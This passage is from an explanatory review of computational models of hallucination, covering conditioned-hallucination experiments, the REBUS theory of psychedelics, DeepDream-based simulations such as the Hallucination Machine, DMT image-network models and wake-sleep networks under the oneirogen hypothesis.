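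All four groups had conditioned hallucinations, but people who heard voices, whether or not they had an illness, had more of them (P = 0.00006) and were more confident about them. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would normally detect it a quarter of the time. In brain scans, tone-sensitive auditory areas were more active when participants reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence, which Powers and colleagues take as evidence that participants really heard something.

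The researchers then fitted a model to each person's answers. One of its parameters, ν, measures the weight of expectation relative to sensory evidence. A value of 1 means equal weight, and a higher value means more weight on expectation. In the number example above, an estimate of 5.2 corresponds to a ratio of 0.25, and an estimate of 8.8 to a ratio of 4. People who heard voices had a higher ν, again regardless of diagnosis. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the link between the chequerboard and the tone was changing.

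These results support the strong-prior account, but they don't show that the expectations themselves were unusually strong. Because ν is a relative weight, weak sensory evidence would also raise it, and the voice-hearing groups were worse at telling tones from noise. A 2024 study by Benrimoh and colleagues, cited in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (Martin, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), found both reduced sensory precision and greater reliance on expectations in hallucination-prone people. Chance variation in auditory cortex activity could also help explain the brain scans, because people may be more likely to report an absent tone when that activity happens to be high. They might then hear something, but expectation would not be the only cause.

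Martin and colleagues repeated the basic finding in a preregistered online experiment with 447 people, using pictures of spiders or flowers instead of a chequerboard. People who scored higher on a hallucination questionnaire reported more conditioned hallucinations and relied more on their expectations, but both effects were small (standardised coefficients of 0.15 and 0.13). More anxious people showed the reverse pattern, even though they also tended to be more hallucination-prone.

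Martin and colleagues had predicted that spiders would either increase or decrease conditioned hallucinations overall, but they found neither effect. Among participants who saw spiders, those who feared them more seemed to have more conditioned hallucinations early on and fewer later. After seeing the data, the team suggested that threat speeds up both learning and unlearning. The interaction behind this explanation was barely significant for how often people reported tones that weren't played (P = 0.0498). Fear of spiders also affected how readily participants reported a tone but not how well they detected one, so their perception may not have changed.

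Some other tasks give similar results. *Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases* links hallucination-proneness to overreliance on expectations when people reproduce time intervals. *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs Are Associated With Shifts Toward Different Types* used a task closer to the visual case, and found that hallucination-prone people were better at using prior knowledge to pick out figures in ambiguous images.

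The source of the expectation may matter, however. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* reports that hallucination-prone people relied more on their own expectations but benefited less from accurate information from the experimenters. Some people may also have both less precise expectations and less precise sensory processing, as *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis* found among people with psychosis-like traits. Hallucination-prone people therefore probably do not have stronger expectations of every kind.

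A faint tone is also much simpler than the figures in Charles Bonnet syndrome. According to Martin and colleagues, a visual version of the conditioning task produced more false reports in people with visual or auditory hallucinations. But when the team tried to condition people to see absent spiders after a neutral cue, it could not produce an effect, even in the control group. The attempt had other technical problems, so it doesn't show that such conditioning is impossible. Still, the conditioning experiments are much better evidence that expectation can add a simple sensation than that it can create an object or a scene.

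### Do psychedelics strengthen or relax expectations?

Carhart-Harris and Friston (2019) propose in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* that psychedelics mainly reduce the influence of expectations, whereas the strong-prior account suggests they would increase it. REBUS stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". In this theory, the drugs stimulate serotonin 2A receptors on cells thought to carry the brain's expectations. This lowers the precision of high-level expectations, including beliefs about the self, so the lower-level signals they normally suppress have more influence.

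Relaxing an expectation does not by itself cause hallucinations. In the number example, lowering the precision of the expectation from 1 to 0.25 moves the estimate from 5.2 to about 4.4, closer to the input. If the input were accurate, perception would become more accurate. REBUS can explain hallucinations only if some of the signals from lower levels arise inside the brain, and Carhart-Harris and Friston include such signals. This explanation works fairly well for geometric patterns, but less well for the human figures and cities that people see at higher doses, which early visual cortex can't produce by itself. When someone sees a face in the folds of a curtain, learned expectations seem to have too much influence rather than too little.

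Carhart-Harris and Friston also describe the drug as flattening the brain's energy landscape, so that activity moves more freely between states. The three-unit network gives a rough idea of what this could do. Halving all its energies to flatten the landscape cuts the time it spends fully on or fully off from 53 to 39 per cent, and it spends the rest in mixed states. In a larger network, this would probably produce unstable, blended images, which match the shifting imagery of psychedelics better than they match a clear, lasting figure.

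Animal experiments suggest that the drugs might also weaken sensory input. When researchers applied serotonin to the primary visual cortex of awake macaques, cells responded less strongly to images but still responded most to the same ones. In mice, a drug that activates the serotonin 2A receptor also weakened responses. In the number example, less precise input moves the estimate towards the expectation, so expectations could dominate even if the drug didn't strengthen them.

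The two accounts can be combined if psychedelics weaken expectations at one level of the hierarchy and thereby make them more influential at another. In REBUS, confident high-level beliefs normally restrain the levels below. A drug that relaxed the belief that curtains don't have faces could therefore let the visual system's expectations about faces have more influence on what the person sees. The results of Powers and colleagues make such a difference between levels plausible, because hearing voices and having a psychotic illness were associated with changes at different levels of their model.

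But a combined account could explain almost any result unless it specified in advance which levels change and at what dose. Carhart-Harris and Friston partly do this by proposing that low doses act mostly on vision while higher doses disrupt the sense of self. A stronger test would give the conditioning task to people on placebo and on several doses of a psychedelic. People should report hearing more tones that were not played if the drug mainly strengthens learned perceptual expectations or weakens sensory input, and fewer if it mainly relaxes those expectations.

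## DeepDream and the simulation of psychedelic imagery

Psychedelic visions can start from something real, as when someone sees a face in the folds of a curtain. DeepDream, a computer procedure, alters photographs in a similar way, turning clouds into birds and horizons into rows of towers. The results resemble many descriptions of psychedelic visions, so several teams have used DeepDream and related image generators to study such visions. But its inventors designed it to inspect neural networks and proposed no theory of the brain.

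### How DeepDream alters a picture

An image classifier learns features that nobody specified, and *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes a way to visualise them. The researchers, then at Google, kept a trained network's connections fixed and adjusted the image instead, a technique known as activation maximisation. For example, they could start from random noise and change it gradually until the classifier responded to it as a banana. This worked well only if they also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The technique sometimes exposed mistakes in what a network had learned. When they maximised the response to "dumbbell", the resulting images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached, perhaps because no training image had shown a dumbbell by itself.

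In these examples, the experimenter decides what will appear. In DeepDream, the experimenter chooses only a layer of the classifier, and the program amplifies whatever that layer detects:

1. The program passes a picture up through the trained classifier and records the activity of every unit in the chosen layer.
2. It calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower that activity.
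3. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activity.
4. It passes the altered picture through the classifier and repeats the process.

According to *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a notebook of Google's code, the program tries to increase the overall size of the layer's activity. If *a_i* is the activity of unit *i*, the quantity to increase is

L = ½ Σ a_i²

The gradient for pixel *p*, which has brightness *x_p*, is

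g_p = Σ a_i × (∂a_i / ∂x_p)

where the last term measures how strongly unit *i* responds to a small change in that pixel. The program then updates the pixel:

new x_p = x_p + s × g_p / (average size of g over all pixels)

The division keeps all the steps about the same size. In the notebook, *s* is 1.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, so few people would notice how much a single step changes the average pixel. The version from TensorFlow, a machine learning library, divides by the spread of the gradient values instead, but otherwise works the same way.

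The gradient formula weights each unit by its activity. Suppose a photograph of a cloud weakly excites two units in the chosen layer, a bird detector with an activity of 3 and a dog detector with an activity of 1, and that the two respond to unrelated features with equal sensitivity. A step that raises the bird detector's activity to 3.3 then raises the dog detector's only to 1.1. After ten such steps without the rescaling, their activities are 7.8 and 2.6. The picture has moved three times as far towards a bird as towards a dog, and the gap keeps growing. A unit with no activity adds nothing to the gradient, so a fish appears only if the changing picture happens to excite a fish detector.

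DeepDream's output depends heavily on the starting picture. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. In this respect DeepDream is closer to an illusion than to a hallucination, because it exaggerates a misreading of an actual stimulus.

The team also started from noise, fed each result back into the network and zoomed in slightly each time, which produced an endless stream of new scenes. They describe these scenes as purely the product of the network. That is fair for the objects, although the noise still influences which features grow first.

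### Low layers and high layers

The choice of layer determines what kind of content appears. Low layers produce strokes and simple ornament, middle layers produce parts of objects, and high layers produce whole animals or buildings. Units in low layers have small receptive fields, so maximising their activity adds edges or textures regardless of the rest of the picture. Units in high layers have large receptive fields, so their gradients can coordinate changes to distant pixels to form a head with two eyes. The content also depends on the training images: a network trained mostly on pictures of animals turned clouds into animals, while one trained on pictures of places turned noise into architecture.

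Two further tricks improve the pictures. The program shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. It also works on a shrunken copy first and then on larger ones, so the same detectors can add large and small features.

The difference between layers resembles the difference between simple and complex hallucinations. In *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017) suggest that a drug or disease might cause one kind or the other by acting on a particular level of the visual hierarchy. They cite studies in which the low layers of a classifier resembled early visual areas, and the high layers resembled an area that helps people recognise objects. The comparison is weaker for geometric hallucinations, because this type of classifier applies the same detectors everywhere in a picture and so has no counterpart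 to the distorted cortical map that turns stripes into tunnels and spirals. DeepDream can cover a photograph in repeating patterns, but it does not explain why people so often see Klüver's four shapes.

### Why DeepDream is not feedback

The classifier used in DeepDream has no top-down connections, although Mordvintsev and colleagues write of turning the network upside down. An outside program calculates the gradient by backpropagation, the method also used to adjust connections during training, and uses it to alter the picture. The classifier's units never receive the gradient. The classifier receives only the altered picture, which enters at the bottom layer like any other picture.

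DeepDream has to change the picture itself to produce its imagery. In the Boltzmann machine, a triangle can form in the hidden layers while the pixels stay clamped to a blank image. Clamping the pixels in DeepDream fixes the activity in every layer of the classifier, so no bird can form. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), a guide to the method, accurately calls it an "image-filtering technique". Some models of psychedelics do have downward connections, including the one in *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics*.

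In 2017, Suzuki and colleagues acknowledged that their classifier was purely feedforward. They claimed only that DeepDream functions similarly to the top-down predictions in theories of predictive processing, and that it does not carry out the same computation. They also wrote that DeepDream clamps the chosen layer, which is misleading because Google's code measures the layer's activity again on each pass and pushes it higher rather than holding it fixed.

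One can defend the comparison with feedback by treating the classifier, the gradient program and the picture as one system, in which information from later layers reaches the pixels. Suzuki and colleagues (2024) also cite evidence that predictive coding networks, which have downward connections, can approximate backpropagation. This makes it more plausible that a brain could calculate something like DeepDream's gradient, but it doesn't show that the visual system uses such a gradient to change what a person sees. Feedback in the brain also cannot change the image on the retina. In *Beyond the reducing valve*, Suzuki (2026) responds to this last point that the altered pixels stand for processing throughout the visual hierarchy and do not imply that experience arises at its lowest level. This leaves open what in the brain corresponds to the picture.

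### The Hallucination Machine

Psychedelic drugs affect mood, attention and the body as well as vision, so it is hard to tell which effects come from the visions themselves. In a 2017 study, the team tried to separate them by showing sober people only the imagery. They filmed their university campus with a panoramic camera, applied DeepDream to every frame and showed the result in a virtual-reality headset, which let viewers look around by turning their heads. The team chose a fairly high layer of the classifier to make the imagery complex and dramatic.

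The program carried some of each frame's pattern over to the next, because the patterns would have kept changing if DeepDream had started afresh on each frame. The carried-over pattern had a weight of 0.9 in moving parts of the scene and 0.1 in still parts, where patterns would have built up too strongly with a higher weight.

The researchers named the system the Hallucination Machine, but its viewers do not hallucinate in the strict sense, because the headset displays everything they see. The system can be used to study whether DeepDream's images resemble psychedelic visions and how such images affect a sober person, but not how a brain would produce them.

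Twelve people with an average age of 21 took part in the first experiment. Each watched the altered video and the original, in an order that varied between participants. Each video lasted three minutes and played twice. After each video, participants answered 17 questions from a questionnaire about altered states. The team compared the answers using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The team treated a value above 3 as evidence of a difference and a value below a third as evidence of no difference.

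The altered video received different ratings on ten of the 17 questions. Seven of these differences were also statistically significant in a conventional test that corrected for the number of questions. These seven concerned intensity, patterns, imagery, arousal, strangeness, vividness and the sense of space. The altered video had no clear effect on ratings of mood, time, control or peacefulness, among others.

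The team then compared the ratings with those of 15 people who had received psilocybin by injection in an earlier study. Of the 14 questions with available data, only overall intensity showed a clear difference, and the researchers concluded that the two experiences were broadly similar. However, none of the 14 comparisons reached their threshold for evidence of no difference, and the Bayes factors for strangeness (2.99) and patterns (2.5) came close to the threshold for a difference. Groups this small could easily miss real differences, so the results are consistent with the researchers' conclusion but do not establish it.

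The control video also leaves it unclear how much of the effect depends on DeepDream in particular, because any striking distortion of a campus scene might seem strange, vivid and intense. A better control would distort the video equally strongly without using features that a network has learned, for example by warping it or adding random texture.

The second experiment tested whether the imagery distorts people's sense of time, as psychedelics often do. Another 22 people learned to associate three tones with durations of one, two and four seconds. They then heard the tones while watching the videos, and tried to hold down a mouse button for the matching duration. Each person watched six three-minute blocks of each video, and the team excluded one participant whose intervals ran in reverse order. On average, people held the button for 1.75, 2.41 and 4.38 seconds. The type of video did not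 affect these intervals (a Bayes factor of 0.19), nor did it affect people's estimates of how long the video had lasted or how fast time had passed.

The imagery did not reproduce the distortions of time that are common with psychedelics. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that these distortions may depend on more general effects of the drugs. This is reasonable, although a longer or more convincing simulation might give a different result. Participants also felt less "really there" during the altered video and were less focused on the timing task.

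Other researchers have since recorded brain activity while people watched DeepDream videos. Suzuki reports that the activity became more varied and that the connections between brain networks changed, which he regards as evidence of similarity to the psychedelic state. But an altered video probably also contains more fine detail than the original, which alone could make brain activity more varied.

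### Adding an image generator

DeepDream's images look nothing like the lifelike figures that people with Charles Bonnet syndrome describe. A huge number of pixel patterns can excite a given unit, but very few of them look like photographs. Suzuki and colleagues (2024) addressed this by coupling a classifier to an image generator, a design that other researchers had published in 2016. The classifier had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the generator to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a natural-looking picture.

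With the generator in place, the program changes the code and leaves the pixels to the generator. If *z* is the code and G(*z*) the picture that the generator makes from it, each step is

new z = z + s × ∂L/∂z, where L depends on the classifier's response to G(z)

The gradient runs from the chosen classifier layer to the picture and then through the generator to the code. Every picture is one that the generator can produce, which keeps it fairly realistic. Each network still passes signals in only one direction, and an outside program again connects them in a loop.

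The researchers varied three settings to match three properties of hallucinations. They included the generator for lifelike hallucinations and left it out for less realistic ones. They used the top layer of the classifier for complex hallucinations and its fourth layer for simple ones. They changed which units the program amplifies to vary how much the hallucination depends on what the person is looking at.

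In the cloud example, the DeepDream rule amplifies both the bird detector and the dog detector, in proportion to their activity. A winner-take-all rule amplifies only the bird detector, the more active of the two. A fixed rule amplifies a unit selected in advance, such as a volcano detector, so a volcano appears whatever the original picture showed. The team used the fixed rule to represent hallucinations that arise spontaneously.

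They ran each simulation for up to 1,000 steps. For sight loss, they also blurred the centre of the starting picture to imitate damage to central vision. They used the generator with the winner-take-all rule as a benchmark for normal sight.

| Simulation | Generator | Units amplified | Layer | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sight (benchmark) | Yes | Most active one | Top | 22.59 |
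| Parkinson's and Lewy body dementia, complex | Yes | One preset | Top | 19.92 |
| Sight loss, complex | Yes | One preset | Top | 22.40 |
| Sight loss, simple | Yes | One preset | Fourth | 6.68 |
| Psychedelic, complex | No | All active ones | Top | 5.52 |
| Psychedelic, simple | No | All active ones | Fourth | 3.42 |

The unaltered photographs scored 28.54. A perfect simulation of normal sight would have returned them unchanged, but the benchmark produced only approximate likenesses. The team attributes this partly to detail lost in the generator's code and partly to the classifier's small number of categories.

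### What the realism scores measure

The realism score, or Inception Score, comes from a separate classifier that labels a set of images:

score = exp(average over images of Σ P(y | x) ln [P(y | x) / P(y)])

P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that this classifier gives to label *y* for image *x*, P(*y*) is the average of that probability over the whole set, and the sum runs over all the labels. The team scored 32 images for each simulation, so the score can range from 1, when the classifier gives every image the same mixture of labels, to 32, when it labels every image with complete confidence and gives each a different label. The score measures how clearly each picture belongs to one category and how varied the set is. Pictures that look real to people usually score well, but the score does not measure realism directly.

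The scoring method affects the comparison between sight loss and psychedelics. Simple hallucinations, such as patterns of coloured stripes, score poorly however natural they look because they contain no object. Complex psychedelic images are also at a disadvantage because the DeepDream rule amplifies several categories at once, while the other two rules amplify only one. The low score of 5.52 may reflect this mixture of categories as well as the missing generator, and the table does not show how much each contributes.

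The scores are also weak evidence of differences between diseases. Simulated complex hallucinations of sight loss scored higher than those of Parkinson's disease and Lewy body dementia (22.40 against 19.92), although the only difference in the settings was the blur in the starting picture. Patients rated their own hallucinations in the opposite order. In the team's interviews, 67 per cent of people with Parkinson's or Lewy body dementia gave theirs 9 or 10 out of 10 for similarity to normal sight, compared with 30 per cent of those with sight loss.

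### Patients and psychedelic users judge the images

The team interviewed 22 patients by video or telephone. Nine had Parkinson's disease, three had Lewy body dementia and ten had Charles Bonnet syndrome. Their descriptions mostly agreed with the profiles the researchers had taken from earlier studies. About nine in ten people in each group said their hallucinations looked real or similar to normal sight. Nearly all described them as spontaneous, although one patient with Parkinson's had seen a pair of slippers turn into rats and run across the bathroom floor. Nine of the ten patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome had both simple and complex hallucinations, while most of the others had only complex ones.

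Seventeen of the patients then looked at grids of images and chose the column that best matched their hallucinations. The first column showed the original photographs, and later columns showed the results of more and more steps, with or without the generator. All the patients preferred the grid made with the generator.

The patients' choices, however, give the model only limited support for complex hallucinations. The ten people with Parkinson's or Lewy body dementia chose images produced by an average of three steps. Apart from the original photographs, every available image had gone through at least five steps, so at least four of the ten must have chosen the photographs. People with sight loss chose an average of 18.6 steps out of a possible 1,000. These choices confirm the patients' earlier reports that their hallucinations look much like ordinary sight, but do not show that the fully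 developed images resemble what they see. The five people who judged simple hallucinations chose much later images, produced by an average of 760 steps.

The researchers tested the psychedelic images in an online survey of people who had taken psilocybin, LSD or DMT in the previous year. They had planned to recruit 200 people, but only 81 completed the survey, and they excluded four for failing attention checks. Because the sample was smaller than planned, they describe their analysis of the remaining 77 as exploratory. In each trial, participants saw six images, three made with the generator and three without, and either chose the one closest to a particular psychedelic experience or skipped the trial.

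Participants chose the images made without the generator far more often, for both simple and complex hallucinations. People who remembered stronger experiences also tended to choose images that had gone through more steps (correlations of 0.33 for complex images and 0.31 for simple ones). For simple hallucinations, the group as a whole preferred images after only ten steps, which suggests that these hallucinations look more like mild distortion than the elaborate kaleidoscopic patterns people associate with these drugs.

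The preference for unrealistic images is strong evidence about how psychedelic visions look. It agrees with the two groups' ratings of similarity to normal sight, in which patients gave their complex hallucinations 8.3 out of 10 and psychedelic users gave theirs 3.2. But the memories were up to a year old, and participants may have chosen the images that looked most like popular psychedelic art, many examples of which were made with DeepDream.

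The survey gave less support to the idea that psychedelic visions depend on the scene in view. The 38 people who had seen complex hallucinations rated them from 1 (completely dependent on existing visual content) to 5 (completely independent). The average was 3.16, slightly towards independence, although the simulation had treated these hallucinations as dependent. Simple hallucinations averaged 2.3, which was closer to the simulation's assumption.

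Suzuki and colleagues suggest that higher doses may make complex visions more independent, but they found no significant correlation between potency and independence. However, participants rated potency relative to their own most intense experience, which is a poor measure of dose. The survey also did not test the DeepDream rule for complex images. The team reports that these images used either the winner-take-all or the fixed rule, and that the choice between them made no reliable difference to participants' preferences.

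### What the settings can explain

The researchers chose the settings to match what people report, which partly explains why the images resemble those reports. A network without the generator was always likely to produce less realistic images, and the team used it for psychedelics because people had already described psychedelic visions as unrealistic. This is a legitimate way to illustrate an experience, and the judgments of patients and drug users provided an independent check. However, it does not identify the cause of the experience, because entirely different procedures could produce similar images.

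The model is weakest at explaining "spontaneous" hallucinations. Nothing inside the network starts them, because the experimenter selects the target unit, just as the modellers in the study of seeing and imagining supplied the hat. The Boltzmann machine explains more, since its own activity determines whether a triangle or a square appears. In the main examples of the classifier-generator study, the targets were a flower, a bird, a mushroom, a lamp and a volcano, whereas about nine in ten of the patients had seen adult human figures. The team accepts that the fixed rule is too simple, because one target always produces the same category of image.

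The team also changed its interpretation of the DeepDream rule. In 2017, it compared the rule to imposing a strong expectation on the sensory input, and in 2024 to relaxing expectations, in line with the REBUS theory. The rule resembles a strong expectation in that it makes a picture conform to features the network has learned. But the picture determines which features grow, and the rule doesn't favor one object as the fixed rule does, so it also resembles a relaxed expectation. Since the same images are compatible with both views, DeepDream can't settle whether psychedelics strengthen or weaken expectations.

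Suzuki and colleagues do not claim to have explained the diseases or the drugs. They state that they did not design the simulations to map directly onto the underlying pathology, and they recommend that future studies use networks closer to the brain's structure. The study succeeds at a more modest aim. It shows that realism, dependence on input and complexity can vary separately, and that people can use generated images to describe experiences that are hard to put into words.

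### Simulating DMT

DMT is a short-acting psychedelic that causes vivid imagery even when the eyes are closed. *Neural network models for DMT-induced visual hallucinations* (Schartner and Timmermann, 2020) illustrates its effects with two existing image networks. Neither network uses DeepDream's method of amplifying a layer.

The first was StyleGAN, NVIDIA's generator of realistic faces. A list of 512 numbers controls features of the face, from its proportions to its hair colour. The network also adds random noise at every layer, which supplies details such as freckles and individual hairs. When Schartner and Timmermann removed the noise, the face became smooth and painterly. They compare this to reports that scenes look "cleaned up" under DMT. Noise ten times stronger than normal in most layers made the face less realistic, and 40 times stronger in the first five layers almost destroyed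 it.

They interpret the generator's layers as the visual hierarchy in reverse. Its early layers represent an area that stores a compact description of a scene, and its output represents the scene the person experiences. They suggest that the noise corresponds to spontaneous activity in early visual areas, which may regulate how much sensory information gets through, and that DMT partly blocks this information. The comparison is strained because StyleGAN's noise carries no information about any scene. Removing it makes a face smoother, whereas cutting off sensory input should stop the person from seeing the face that is actually there.

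Their second network performs style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. In the original method, a program changes the picture to reduce

total error = c × (difference in content) + d × (difference in style)

The numbers *c* and *d* set the importance of each part. The program measures content by comparing activity in later layers of a classifier, and style by comparing how features occur together in earlier and intermediate layers. Schartner and Timmermann used a faster version to combine a generated portrait of a child with an abstract painting. They treat the portrait as information from the eyes and the painting's style as the brain's own contribution. A moderate weight on style produced a distorted but recognisable portrait, which they compare to a medium dose. A very high weight almost obliterated the face, which they compare to a high dose.

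High doses of DMT can also bring entirely new scenes, so Schartner and Timmermann accept that the brain would have to supply content as well as style. They also note that style transfer can depict nearly any visual hallucination, given suitable starting images. This flexibility is useful for illustration, but it weakens style transfer as a scientific model because hardly any report could count against it. They tested no participants and call their interpretations speculative, but they suggest a practical test in which people who have taken DMT choose the most accurate images from a gallery.

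Both networks imply that DMT weakens sensory input, which seems to conflict with evidence that psychedelics increase the flow of signals from lower to higher brain areas. Schartner and Timmermann reply that some of these signals may begin within the visual system, much as REBUS assumes, but neither network simulates such signals.

### Adding a judgement of reality

In the 2024 interviews, half of the people with Parkinson's or Lewy body dementia could tell their hallucinations from reality, a quarter could not, and the rest sometimes could. The classifier and generator can make an image look more or less lifelike, but neither models the judgment of whether it is real.

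In 2026, Suzuki proposed adding a discriminator to distinguish sensory states that came from the world from those that came from within. He compares it to reality monitoring, the process by which people make this distinction. The generator had already been trained with a discriminator, which learned to tell generated images from photographs while the generator learned to fool it. In his account, hallucinations in Parkinson's disease occur when the generator produces a lifelike image of the wrong thing, while those in schizophrenia occur when the discriminator too readily accepts internal content as real.

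He attributes psychedelic visions to a weakened generator, which exposes the features that the classifier uses to sort images. Changes too small for a person to see can alter a classifier's label, so some of these features must differ from the ones people consciously use to recognise objects. This may explain why DeepDream's images look alien even when they contain recognisable animals. However, his account assumes that the brain contains similar hidden features and that normal vision suppresses them, and no experiment has yet shown either.

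Suzuki also proposes an experiment in which participants would judge whether images were real or generated. The images would be made with and without the generator, after different numbers of steps. He predicts that people will accept images as real after fewer steps when the generator is used. He also predicts that judgments will change more gradually with the number of steps when the program amplifies a higher layer, and that people with vivid mental imagery will accept more images as real.

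The prediction about the generator is a weak test, because it was trained to make images that look real. The prediction about mental imagery is more informative, because the researchers would not be building the result into the images. But that experiment would still measure how people judge images on a screen. The participants would take the discriminator's role themselves, so the results would show little about how someone comes to mistake internally generated content for the world.

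## Wake-sleep networks and the dream account of psychedelics

DeepDream has no downward connections, so it cannot show how stronger feedback would affect perception. A newer model of psychedelics has such connections and gives them the main role. In *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics*, Colin Bredenberg and three colleagues propose that drugs such as LSD shift the waking brain partway towards a dreaming state. They call this the oneirogen hypothesis, after oneirogens, substances that bring on dreams. Their model is a neural network that learns by alternating between perceiving images and generating its own.

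### Learning awake and asleep

*The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) introduced the training method, using a network with two separate sets of connections. Recognition connections run up from the image through the hidden layers, and generative connections run back down. Unlike in the DBM, only one set drives the units at any moment, but the units switch on by the same logistic rule.

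In the wake phase, the network receives a real image, and the recognition connections activate each layer in turn up to the top. The program then adjusts the generative connections so that each layer would better reproduce the one below:

change in w_kj = ε × s_k × (s_j − p_j)

Unit *k* is in the layer above unit *j*. The state *s* of a unit is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off, ε is a small learning rate, and p_j is the probability that the generative connections would have switched unit *j* on. If unit *k* is on, its downward connection to *j* gets stronger when *j* is on and weaker when *j* is off. The change is largest when the generative connections gave a low probability to the state *j* was actually in.

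In the sleep phase, the network receives no image. Units in the top layer switch on at random according to their biases, and the generative connections carry this activity down to the pixels. Hinton and colleagues call the resulting image a fantasy. The hidden units that produced it are on record, so the program can train the recognition connections to recover them:

change in w_jk = ε × s_j × (s_k − q_k)

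Here q_k is the probability that the recognition connections would have switched unit *k* on, given the activity in the layer below.

Suppose that unit *k* represents a vertical stroke, unit *j* is a pixel on that stroke, and the learning rate is 0.1. In the wake phase, both units are on, but the generative connections gave the pixel only a 60 per cent chance of being on. The downward weight from *k* to *j* therefore rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04. In the sleep phase, the stroke unit switches on and turns the pixel on, but the recognition connections would have detected the stroke only 30 per cent of the time. The upward weight from *j* to *k* therefore rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07. If the pixel had appeared in a fantasy without the stroke unit being on, the upward weight would have fallen by 0.03.

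The method worked well on small images of handwritten digits. After training a separate network on each digit, Hinton and colleagues found that the networks' fantasies looked very similar to real examples. They also wanted to describe the data economically. A single network trained on all ten digits could describe a new image in about 37 bits, compared with 59 bits for a code based only on how often each pixel is on.

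A weakness of the method is that the sleep phase trains recognition on fantasies, which look little like real images early in training. *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models* (2018) adds that the sleep phase does not always improve the overall objective and that training may never converge. The recognition connections also switch on each unit in a layer independently of the others, so they cannot represent two rival explanations of an image when only one can be true.

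### Moving between wake and sleep

Bredenberg and colleagues add a number, also called α, which works in the opposite direction to the acetylcholine factor in the Charles Bonnet model: raising it strengthens feedback. The activity of each layer is

activity = mix(input from below, input from above; α) + random noise

Only input from below counts when α is 0, as in the wake phase, and only input from above counts when α is 1, as in the sleep phase. Training uses only these two values. To simulate a psychedelic, the researchers keep showing the trained network an image and set α between 0 and 1. A real drug would presumably affect some neurons more than others, so the single value they use for the whole network represents an average.

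At 0 or 1, signals travel through the layers in one direction, so a single pass is enough. The model contains loops only at intermediate values, where each layer depends on both of its neighbours, which in turn depend on it. The researchers therefore updated all the layers together for 800 steps.

The way the two inputs combine affects what the hallucinations look like. If a pixel has a brightness of 1 in the real image and 0 in the feedback, then with α at 0.5 a simple average would fade it to 0.5, while a rule that takes the larger input would leave it at 1. Bredenberg and colleagues chose a rule between these two because they wanted hallucinations to appear on top of the real image without dimming it. The real image therefore persists at moderate values of α partly because of this choice.

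Another difference from the DBM is that the hallucination appears in the lowest layer, which mixes the picture with feedback. The researchers can therefore display that layer's activity as an image without decoding the hidden layers.

### Dendrites and the serotonin 2A receptor

The biological argument concerns pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Each has two groups of dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Basal dendrites, near the cell body, mostly receive input from the senses and lower areas. Apical dendrites extend towards the surface of the cortex and mostly receive input from higher areas. In the model, the basal dendrites carry the recognition signal and the apical dendrites carry the generative signal, so α represents how much the apical dendrites influence the cell's firing.

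Classical psychedelics stimulate the serotonin 2A receptor, which is common on apical dendrites. In experiments that Bredenberg and colleagues cite, these drugs strengthened the transmission of apical signals and weakened that of basal signals. The receptor also occurs on inhibitory cells that act near the cell body, so stimulating it there could further reduce the influence of basal input. Apical input also gains influence during sleep, and the same type of inhibitory cell contributes to this change in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. A psychedelic could therefore raise α in some of the same ways that sleep does.

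Each step in this argument has some experimental support, but from separate studies, and much of the drug evidence comes from slices of brain tissue. Bredenberg and colleagues know of no experiment that has manipulated these inputs in a living animal to show that a psychedelic raises top-down influence.

### What happens as α rises

The main network was trained on handwritten digits. When it received a digit and α increased, it first added strokes that were not in the picture. At the highest values, the image was unrelated to the real digit but still consisted of smooth, roughly digit-like lines. Digit-like patterns emerged in the same way when the network received a black image, which represented closed eyes. Unlike the Charles Bonnet network, this one needed no slow homeostatic adjustment first, which fits how quickly psychedelics act.

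Two controls show that the images depend on learned feedback. Bredenberg and colleagues raised α in an untrained network, and they increased the random noise in each unit of a trained network without raising α. Both changes produced something like white noise instead of strokes.

A second network, trained on small colour photographs, produced only ripples. The researchers compare these to the "breathing" and "rippling" surfaces that people report at low doses, but they say this network was not powerful enough to generate realistic photographs. The ripples may therefore reflect the generator's limits more than the drug's effects.

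As α rose, individual units became more variable even when the picture stayed the same, and a separate classifier made more mistakes reading the digit from the network's activity. But correlations between pairs of units across many pictures hardly changed. These results are compatible because a higher α mainly affects how the network responds to a single picture. A network that receives a 3 normally stays among the states that represent a 3, and a higher α lets it visit states that represent other digits. Over many pictures, it still visits much the same states as before, because it has learned to generate in sleep what it perceives when awake, so units that usually rise and fall together continue to do so.

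Some human evidence supports both effects. Many studies find that brain activity becomes more varied under psychedelics, and a 2024 experiment found only small changes in the correlations in activity between brain regions when people on psilocybin performed a task. The first finding gives the model little support, because the noise control also made units more variable. The second is more distinctive, but brain scanners average over huge numbers of neurons, and the model's prediction concerns individual cells.

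Plasticity, measured as the average relative change in the network's weights, rose sharply at intermediate values of α. The learning rules help explain this. In a trained network, predicted and actual activity largely agree, so the weights change little on average, but hallucinated activity disturbs that agreement. In normal training, apical synapses also learn only in the wake phase and basal synapses only in the sleep phase, while an intermediate α lets both learn at once. If the drug controls these learning periods as well as the activity, apical plasticity disappears again at very high doses.

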